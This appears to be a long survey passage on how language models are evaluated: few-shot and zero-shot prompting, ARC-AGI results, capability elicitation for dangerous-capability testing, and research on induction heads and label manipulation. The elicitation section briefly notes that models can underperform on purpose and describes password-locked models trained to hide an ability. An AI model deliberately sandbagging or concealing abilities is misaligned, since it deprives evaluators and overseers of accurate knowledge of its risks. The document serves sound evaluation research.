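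The formula shows why failure in a few-shot test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the hypothetical model has a 0.95 probability of attempting the right task and scores 20%, its accuracy on that task is only about 0.2. A zero-shot score of 42% is compatible with an accuracy of 0.9, because the tester doesn't know how often the model attempted the wrong task.

A model can fail even a few-shot test for reasons other than lack of ability. The model that Kojima and colleagues tested, for example, did worse at arithmetic when it had no room to write out its working.

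### Comparing base models with tuned ones

A zero-shot comparison between a base model and an instruction-tuned one is unfair to the base model, because zero-shot prompts suit tuned models and may understate what base models can do. Both kinds of model can use examples. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) used few-shot prompts with worked steps to compare 19 models, some base and some with further training, on six sets of reasoning, knowledge and programming questions.

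Suppose a base model scores 20% on a mathematics test without examples and 60% with them, while its tuned version scores 62% without examples and 63% with them. Tuning appears to add 42 points in the zero-shot comparison but only 3 in the few-shot comparison, which suggests that most of the zero-shot gain came from the tuned model being better at recognising what a question requires. Someone who wants to know whether tuning taught the model any mathematics therefore needs the few-shot comparison.

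Fu and colleagues used their results to judge how capable an untuned model might become after tuning. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% on MMLU, close to the 64.5% of the base model behind GPT-3.5. The gap was wider on GSM8K, where LLaMA scored 50.9% and the GPT-3.5 base model scored 66.6%. They concluded that with good tuning LLaMA could perhaps match the ChatGPT of the time. However, they copied many scores from other papers and ran only the missing tests, so the comparison was less uniform than it needed to be.

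This argument matters most to developers, who have to choose between base models before spending money on tuning them. Qian and colleagues found that five examples usually give a more useful signal during training, which also supports testing with examples. The argument has little force for someone choosing between two finished chat models, since both can follow a plain request.

### Learning from examples as the ability itself

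François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, gives a different reason for showing a model examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A high score on a familiar kind of task shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data or by building in the right knowledge. To measure intelligence, a tester has to consider how much the system knew and practised beforehand, how far the new tasks differ from the old ones, and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

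By this standard, zero-shot and five-shot tests of school science both mostly measure the results of earlier training. The examples in MMLU show the form of the answer but teach almost no science, so Chollet's argument gives no reason to prefer the few-shot version. His argument does support tests in which the model must learn something from the prompt that it could not have known already. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few tasks of this kind, such as using an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once.

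#### Many-shot learning

If examples only identify the task, accuracy should soon level off as more are added. After six examples, the invented model above would be almost certain of the task and have an accuracy of 0.898, and more examples could not raise it above 0.9. Gains that continue over hundreds of examples would suggest that a model is also learning how to do the task.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, once prompts could be long enough to hold them. Models scored substantially higher with these prompts than with few-shot prompts on a wide variety of tasks. With enough examples, they could overcome biases from their training and learn numerical functions with many inputs, with results comparable to fine-tuning. These findings are hard to explain if the model is only choosing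 from a short list of familiar tasks.

But Agarwal's team also found that a long list of questions with no answers could be quite effective, particularly for complex reasoning. Such a list contains no solutions for the model to learn from, so some of the many-shot gain must come from something else, such as a clearer idea of the subject. A score after a thousand examples is also a poor guide to what a user will get from a short request, and is closer to a measure of what the model could do after some training.

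#### Puzzles that need examples

Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzle below is an invented and much easier one, with numbers in place of colours:

```
3 0 0      0 0 3
0 0 0  →   0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0

0 0 0      0 0 0
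0 0 5  →   5 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0
```

The first pair fits several rules. The grid might have rotated a quarter turn, the number might have moved to the top right corner, or the grid might have been mirrored. The second pair rules out the first two and leaves the mirror image. Without the pairs there would be no puzzle, so giving this test zero-shot would require stating the rule, which would change what the test measures.

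Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles, although people can solve every puzzle with no training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, and the winner had reached 91.25%. The entries had to run offline.

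Accuracy alone does not measure efficiency, which is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. By Chollet's definition, a system that tries an enormous number of candidate rules is less intelligent than one that solves the same puzzles by finding the rule quickly.

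#### Learning by exploration

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures efficiency directly. It puts a model into a small turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to work out both by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper describing the benchmark, counts the actions a system needs on its first encounter with a game. A system beats the test if, averaged over all the private games, it needs no more actions than people do.

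ARC-AGI-3 is a zero-shot test by the usual definition, because its prompt contains no solved games. But it was designed to measure learning within the context and requires a great deal of it. The model in effect collects its own examples by trying moves and seeing what happens. The number of examples in the prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much learning a test requires. A five-shot trivia test, for example, may require almost no learning.

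*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition that shows this kind of learning. Its agents guess a game's rules, test each guess with a few actions, and record the confirmed and rejected rules in files they can read later. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

The best commercial models started low and improved within months. When the test appeared, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model two scores, which depended on how much of its earlier work it could keep between moves. It scored 62.7% when it kept only notes that it had chosen to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning. Faisal gives these figures for December:

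| Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A system that learns from experience needs access to that experience, so the higher scores are arguably the better measure of learning. The lower scores are better for ranking models, because they come from a set-up that is the same for every provider. In both set-ups, leading models can now work out unfamiliar games by playing them, so any version of Chollet's argument that assumes they can't is out of date.

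#### How much the puzzles measure

It is less clear that success at these puzzles amounts to general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a benchmark based on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Frieder's account gives this worry some support, because he attributes his scores to many design, inference and training choices. One of his entries in each competition used weights trained by reinforcement learning. A team can therefore raise its score partly by building a system that suits the puzzles.

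One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The ARC-AGI results seem best read in the same way, as good evidence of one general ability but not a replacement for tests of knowledge, writing or long projects. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

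### Whether the score still measures the named ability

A few-shot score may reflect skill at picking up patterns instead of the ability named in the benchmark's title. This is not a problem for ARC-AGI, which is meant to measure how well a model learns a rule from examples. For other benchmarks, whether it is a problem depends on what the examples contain.

Five solved anatomy questions show a model that the answer is a letter, and perhaps how hard the questions are, but not which nerve supplies the diaphragm. A model that gets this right in a sixth question must have known the anatomy, so the examples have barely affected the ability being tested. Five solved logic puzzles can reveal much more if the same trick solves all of them. The score then reflects both logical ability and the ability to spot and reuse the trick, so the objection to using examples is fair in that case.

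Testers can often find out which case they have by keeping the form of the examples and changing the content, for instance by replacing the five logic puzzles with five that need different methods. If the score stays the same, the examples were mostly showing the model what to do. If it falls to the zero-shot level, the improvement came from the method the original examples shared, and the tester should report the result as learning from examples.

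Zero-shot scores also reflect more than the ability the test is named for. To answer a logic puzzle without examples, a model has to understand the instruction, guess what form the answer should take and then solve the puzzle. Removing the examples keeps the model from copying a method, but it makes the result depend more on how well the model interprets the instruction. Misinterpretation is a small problem for a current instruction-tuned model given a clearly worded puzzle, but it can account for most of the failures of a base model, or of any model on a task as loosely specified as the table of records.

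## The case for testing the most a model can do

Zero-shot and few-shot testers fix the prompt in advance so that scores are easy to compare. But some testers need to know what a model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it, such as a government checking whether it could help an attacker break into a power company's network, or a laboratory checking whether it could design a new drug. A bare request may produce a refusal or a careless first attempt, and five solved examples are little help with a task that takes days of work with tools.

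Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers may rewrite the prompt, allow more tokens for reasoning, add tools such as a command line, or train the model further. They do this to estimate the model's ceiling performance, the best it can do, rather than its default performance, which is how it behaves out of the box.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

To say that a model can do something is to say that it succeeds under some conditions. Let *s*(*B*) be its success rate under conditions *B*, which include the prompt, the tools and the token limit. If a tester tries a set *T* of all the conditions *C* that a user could arrange, then, leaving luck aside,

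$$\max_{B \in T} s(B) \;\le\; \max_{B \in C} s(B)$$

The left side is the best score the tester has measured, and the right side is the ceiling. For a default score, *T* contains a single set of conditions. Success under those conditions shows that the model can do the task, but failure shows only that it didn't succeed with that prompt. Testing more conditions can raise the left side, but the scores alone can't show that it has reached the ceiling. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that a model can underperform on purpose, so behavioural tests can't set an upper limit on its ability unless it cooperates.

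A developer who overestimates a dangerous ability may delay a harmless product or add unnecessary safeguards, but one who underestimates it may release the model without safeguards, and can't take it back if the weights are public. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, points out that a thief or an employee could modify a model, and that users of a widely available model will try many approaches. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

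### What it means to have a capability

On the simplest definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think this is too generous, because success can be a coincidence. Someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will sort that collection perfectly even if they can't detect forgeries. A model told to answer "57" to everything will likewise get 23 + 34 right without adding.

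They therefore say that a model has a capability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying", meaning that its output is best explained as directed at the task. They use the word without assuming that the model has intentions. To test for trying, they suggest changing the question and checking how the answer responds. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The tester discards outputs that fail this test and calculates the success rate from the rest.

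This definition works well for some models that succeed only after examples. The invented model scored 42% without examples and 86% with them. In the first version of the story, without examples, it attempted the right task on 40 of 100 questions and got 36 of those right, a success rate of 90%. The tester discards the other six correct answers because they came from doing something else. With examples, the model attempts the right task 95 times, and its success rate is still 90%. The model had the ability all along, and the examples made it try more often. Harding and Sharadin partly interpret few-shot prompts this way. They think a chain of thought is different, because it raises the chance of success when the model is already trying.

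The definition also excludes correct answers that come from copying. Suppose a model repeats the last label in its examples, and that label happens to be correct. If the tester changes the question so that a different label is correct, the model still gives the same answer, so its first answer doesn't count as a success.

The second version of the story, in which the examples taught the model how to do the task, is the hard case. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as part of the conditions and require only one favourable set of conditions, so on their view this model has the capability too. That seems wrong if the examples supplied the rule. Suppose a model can decode an invented cipher only after seeing five solved messages. Saying that it can work out a cipher from five solved messages is more accurate than saying that it could already decode this one.

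Harding and Sharadin do allow narrower claims about what a model can do in a particular deployment, where some conditions are fixed. For example, if users never provide solved messages, the model can't decode the cipher for them. But even a narrower claim can mislead. Without examples, the first version of the model still succeeds in 90% of its attempts, although its users get a correct answer only 42% of the time. Harding and Sharadin suggest also reporting how often a model tries, which would reveal the difference.

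They recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, because identical prompts can handicap one model more than another. Testers then have to search equally hard for each model's best conditions, which is more difficult to check than whether two prompts match.

### What rules and guidance require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its provisions on elicitation apply to the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

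Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign the Code to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating a model. Examples include more computation, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, elicitation must match what people who might misuse the model could manage and how the developer expects customers to use it, including the software around it. Another appendix entitles testers to a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, where appropriate, and to enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. It gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Developers can run lighter tests between full assessments without meeting these requirements.

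The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with Appendix 3.2. It mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" in tests on weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would score 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the attempts were independent. That figure is realistic only for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

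METR's guidelines give a more detailed procedure. Testers first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available software for working on long tasks. They then run it on practice tasks, study its failures and try to fix them before moving on to separate test tasks. What they do about a failure in the final test depends on its cause:

| Type of failure | Example | What the tester does in the final test |
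|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leaves it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treats it as spurious, or leaves it after a reasonable attempt at a fix on the practice tasks |

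Counting a refusal as a success makes sense here because a small amount of further training would probably remove the refusal, though this assumes that the model would then have finished the task. It would make no sense in a test of what customers experience. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate ability if testers wrongly classify failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss an easy fix. It hopes that an experienced small team could complete the work within a month. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

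The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a checklist for its own experiments. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists elicitation methods that include prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. Researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, keep practice and test material separate, and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. Without the baseline, nobody can tell how much of the final score came from elicitation.

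### How much elicitation can add

METR (2024) measured how much training, tools and prompting improved performance on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering science questions. Each version of GPT-4 worked as an agent, with software that let it take one action after another, and had up to 500,000 tokens per task.

| Model and set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple agent, demonstration in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
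| GPT-4 after OpenAI's further training, simple agent | 30% ± 6 |
| The same trained model with better prompts and tools, choosing the best of eight actions at each step | 38% ± 6 |

Further training added 26 points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's improvements added eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among eight actions. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so extra software can also lower a score.

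The base model's 5% came from a prompt with a demonstration, so a tester who relied on that result would have badly underestimated what the model could do with training. But METR had spent only a day or two on that prompt and thought a better one would narrow the gap. It had also picked tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents, which may have exaggerated the gains. METR couldn't train the model's weights freely, though, so a developer might have achieved larger gains.

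UK AISI says more broadly that research has found improvements comparable to using five to twenty times more computation in training, but it doesn't break this down by method. METR's percentages describe models several generations old, and developers do far more training before release today. The set-up can still make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

### Expert results and ordinary use

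A specialist who spends weeks on prompts and tools may get a higher score from a model than any customer will. Someone choosing a model for a help desk would learn little from that score and might choose the wrong model.

Supporters of ceiling tests can accept this, since they are asking a different question. They can also reply that finding a good method takes more skill than using it. Kojima and colleagues had to discover "Let's think step by step", but afterwards anyone could type it. Ordinary users can therefore adopt an expert's prompt within a day. This reply is weaker for methods that need expensive hardware or access to a model's weights.

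Testers can also limit their search to what a particular group of users could get a model to do. UK AISI considers how malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computers. The EU's requirement that testing match likely misuse has the same purpose, but companies don't always explain how they meet such a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety plan 50% on this point. The plan listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not relate them to the effort likely attackers would make.

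### When to stop searching

Testers can always try another prompt. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after release. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce large gains within a week.

METR gives testers a rule for when to stop trying to improve a model's score. They should deal with every spurious failure on the practice tasks, and can then stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. They must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, but they don't have to prove that no improvement is possible. METR also recommends a safety margin for later improvements and, ideally, a second team that tries to beat the result. Testers can also check the procedure by running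 it on a model with a known hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal an ability only after a password, then measured how well different methods recovered it.

A long search for the best prompt will also turn up some that score well by luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% and a tester tries 100 equally good prompts on sets of 100 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of five points, so the best score will average about 62% or 63% if the errors are independent. On new questions, the winning prompt will score about 50%. This is why METR and UK AISI separate practice material from test material, and why METR treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign.

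Failing to find an ability after a month of competent work doesn't prove that the model lacks it, but it is much better evidence than failing after one request, provided that the report describes the work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies, argues that a claim about capability made without describing the elicitation is really a claim about a test set-up.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

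A tester who fine-tunes a model to find out whether it can already do a task could, with enough training, teach it the task. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and the original training. In their view, its success is only indirect evidence about the earlier model. They think this evidence is good when the fine-tuning needed very little computation, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computation needed.

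Testers can also look at how often the model succeeded before tuning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which examines whether reinforcement learning adds new skills, separates problems a model has practically no chance of solving, problems it solves reliably, and an uncertain region between them. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and tuning raises this to 80%. Before tuning, it had an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 independent attempts, so some of the ability was probably already there. If it had failed all of 10,000 attempts, the tuning more likely created the ability, though a better prompt might still have revealed it. With multiple-choice questions, testers would also have to allow for guessing.

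Whether training adds a skill or brings out one the model already had often matters less for a decision about risk. If a criminal could make a stolen model dangerous with an afternoon of training, the developer needs to know that in either case. METR therefore aims to measure what is accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". It rules out training on solutions to the test tasks, since that would show only that the model can memorise them. The distinction does matter for a claim about general capability, and a score after heavy tuning describes the tuned model rather than the one the public can use.

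## Whether models copy the examples or learn from them

Solved examples may raise a model's score by setting the format of the answer, helping the model recognise a task it could already do, teaching it a new rule, or giving it something to copy. Critics of few-shot testing often suspect copying, while defenders usually have task recognition in mind. To tell these effects apart, researchers have altered the examples and traced the computation inside smaller models.

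### Four effects in one prompt

Suppose a benchmark of restaurant reviews counts a review as negative if it contains any complaint, and a tester uses this prompt:

```
The soup was cold and the bill was wrong. → negative
A lovely evening from start to finish. → positive
Delicious fish, but we waited an hour for it. → negative
Delicious bread, but the waiter was rude. →
```

The right answer is "negative". Without the examples, a model might have answered "mixed", which a rigid scoring rule would count as wrong. The examples may have helped only by showing that the answer is one of two words. They may also have made it clear that the task is to judge the customer's opinion. The model could then have given the rudeness more weight than the bread without learning to do so from the examples. Or it may have learned the benchmark's rule from the review of the fish, where one complaint outweighs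 the praise. It may also have copied that review's label because both reviews begin with "Delicious". Copying the last label or the most common one would also have given the right answer.

A tester can change the prompt to find out which of these happened:

| Effect | Altered prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Replace the three reviews with lines from a weather report, but keep the labels | The score stays up |
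| Task recognition | Keep the three reviews, but choose their labels at random | The score stays up here but falls with the weather report |
| Task learning | Replace "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar" | The model answers "foo" |
| Copying | Change the last line to "Delicious fish, and no wait at all." | The model still answers "negative" |

A model that copies the label of the most similar review will also answer "foo", so that answer is evidence of learning only if the model still succeeds when copying that label would give the wrong answer. The tester also needs many questions, because a model can get a single one right by chance.

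### Induction heads

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that move information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and brings forward information from those with the highest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, describes heads that complete repeated patterns. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more probable:

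$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

This takes two heads in different layers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the steps in a small two-layer model. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of B also records that A preceded it. When A appears again, a head in the second layer compares it with these records and gives most weight to the positions that followed an earlier A. It then brings forward the tokens at those positions. If several different tokens followed A, the result approximates their frequencies:

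$$P(b \mid a) \approx \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ followed } a}{\text{number of times } a \text{ appeared earlier}}$$

In the restaurant prompt, two of the three labels that follow earlier arrows are "negative". An induction head that matched only the arrow would give "negative" a probability of two-thirds, regardless of the last review. This would simply be copying, and would produce something like GPT-3's preference for labels that were common in its examples.

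Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads do more than literal copying and play a major role in in-context learning generally. Their early evidence came from very small models, in which these heads appeared during training at the same time that in-context learning improved. If few-shot scores depended mainly on such heads, it would be hard to rule out that models were copying the examples.

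### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, found another mechanism. Certain heads produce a function vector, a compact numerical representation of the task the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, explain how to find these heads. Take a task such as giving the opposite of a word. The researcher runs many prompts with ten examples each through the model and averages each head's output. The next step is to shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might come with "short", and the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The researcher then replaces one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measures how much more probable the right answer becomes:

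$$\text{score} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled, output replaced}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

The heads with the highest scores are the function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector. When Yin and Steinhardt inserted this vector into models processing shuffled examples, most recovered most of the accuracy they had with intact examples. An average over many prompts can't contain the answer to a new question, so the model must have worked out the answer from its representation of the task.

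Yin and Steinhardt then compared the two kinds of head in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all the tasks, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy, but some heads are of both kinds. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads intact in models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads did. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

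Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with the earlier findings mainly to a difference in what the two groups measured. Olsson's group measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than its accuracy on few-shot tasks. In most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads mattered more for the token-prediction measure, and function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy.

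The two mechanisms, induction heads and function-vector heads, may still be related. Yin and Steinhardt examined Pythia, a family of open models released with versions saved during training. Induction heads formed after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

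These results are good evidence that few-shot accuracy on ordinary language tasks doesn't come mainly from repeating tokens, but they don't show that the models learned the tasks from the examples. A function vector could equally represent a task that the model had learned in training and only had to identify from the examples.

### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

#### Random labels

The best-known evidence for task recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, including GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

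Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points in set-ups where the model had to predict a label from the text. Models given only texts or only labels did no better overall than models given no examples. The format of paired texts and labels therefore mattered, even though it hardly mattered whether the pairs were correct.

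Min and colleagues say that whether the models learned from the examples depends on the definition of learning. The models mostly did not learn in the narrow sense of picking up the relationship between texts and labels, but they did in the broader sense of adapting to the kind of text, the possible labels and the format. Either way, they must already have been able to do much of the task.

But random labels are a fairly weak test of whether a model can learn from correct ones. When there are only two labels, about half of the random ones will be correct, and the rest don't follow a different rule. There are also exceptions to the averages, such as one set of financial statements on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

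#### Reversed labels

Reversing every label is a sharper test, because the examples then consistently contradict what the model learned in training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversing the labels usually made the predictions of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse, which means the models must have been using the labels.

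In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues found that the effect depended on model size. They used 16 examples for each label and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples should score below 50%. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 fell no further than guessing. But text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Suppose it followed the reversed labels on a share *s* of the questions and ignored them on the rest:

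$$90.3(1-s) + 9.7s = 22.5$$

This gives *s* = 0.84, so the model followed the examples on roughly five questions in six.

#### Meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion version did much better. Larger models also gained more from extra examples.

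Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy but did not improve with model size or more examples, whereas task learning improved with both. Min's and Wei's results are compatible because smaller models mostly recognised tasks, while larger ones could also learn new pairings of texts and labels.

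Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen both a model's use of its existing knowledge and its ability to learn from examples. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 8B scored 9.6 points higher than the base version. When the labels were reversed, the instruction-tuned PaLM models never scored below chance, while the largest base version fell to 31%. A tuned model's failure to follow reversed labels is poor evidence that it can't learn from examples, because it may have learned the pairing but still given more weight to the ordinary meaning of "positive". But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and did follow reversed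 labels, so the effect depends on the kind of tuning.

### Copying from a similar example

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the examples at random, so few would have closely resembled the test question. Lyu and colleagues found that copying becomes a problem when the examples are similar to the question. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones. When they chose the examples most similar to each question, random labels hurt its performance much more.

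They then put the test review itself among the examples, sometimes with the wrong label. The table shows how often two models repeated the label given in the example.

| Label on the identical review | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

When the examples included an identical review with the wrong label, GPT-J gave that label 73.9% of the time. It was clearly relying on the example, because with ordinary examples it got 84.4% of these product reviews right and so would normally have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time. That high accuracy also means the figures for correct labels provide little evidence about copying.

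Copying the label may not have been a mistake. If an employer shows a new clerk a review labelled "negative" and then hands over the same review, the clerk can sensibly repeat the label to follow the employer's standard. Copying is a mistake when the two reviews are only similar and the difference between them changes the answer.

Copying can cancel the benefit of examples. On six sets of reviews and tweets, GPT-J averaged 61.0% without examples. The average fell to 58.5% when Lyu's team took the sentences most similar to each input from a large collection of text, labelled them at random and added them as examples. It rose to 65.8% when the team instead used the sentences next to the similar ones and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" and "bad" for "great" and "terrible". The labels were still random, so the gain came from making copying harder while keeping the information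 about the task.

### Patterns that models cannot have memorised

Experiments with film reviews cannot rule out that a model saw the same task, or even the same questions, in training. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Illusion or Algorithm?* by building tasks from random tokens. They tested ten Pythia models, with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and several Llama models, each on 1,000 questions per task. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right token the highest probability of coming next.

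In the simplest task, a random sequence appears once, followed by some unrelated tokens, and then begins again. The model has to supply the sequence's last token. A harder version inserts different random tokens into each copy. In the word-position task, the model has to work out from examples which word to repeat:

```
lamp river nine coat → river
seven bark glass tune → bark
milk corner page wool →
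```

The answer is "corner", because the rule is to give the second word. In the fourth task, the model uses examples to learn which label goes with each random word, then labels a new sequence that contains one of those words. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated sequence | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
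| The same, with ten random tokens inserted in each copy | 8.7 | 45.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Give the last of four words | 16.2 | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Give the second of four words | 2.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Label a sequence by the word it contains | 55.2 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten distracting words | 37.1 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

The sequences are random, so a model can't have memorised them in training. Niu and colleagues conclude, convincingly, that in-context learning is more than recall of training data. But the near-perfect scores in the first row are for copying, so they show that a model can find and use a pattern in its prompt, not that it can learn other kinds of rule.

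The word-position task is more informative about learning, because a model must use the examples to work out which word to copy. Pythia 12B did well when the answer was the last word, but its 22.4% on the second word is slightly below the 25% expected from picking one of the four words at random. The labelling task gives better evidence of learning, because nothing before the examples would have led these models to connect the words with their labels.

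#### Rarer tokens

If a model copied sequences by a strict rule, it wouldn't matter which tokens they contained. Olsson's group had described induction heads as working regardless of which tokens are involved. To test this, Niu and colleagues needed to know how common each token was in the training data. Counting the tokens would have taken too much computation, so they used each token's number in the model's vocabulary as a proxy. The usual method of building a vocabulary adds the most common combinations of characters first, so a higher number usually means a rarer token.

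Accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer. For Pythia 12B, the correlation between token number and accuracy was −0.76, and it was also strongly negative at the other sizes. The gap between common and rare tokens was widest soon after the models began to copy sequences. It then narrowed, but stopped shrinking after roughly 20,000 training steps. The gap was similar across the larger models. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning generalises to new sequences but still depends on the statistics of the training data, so it is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, which would treat every symbol alike.

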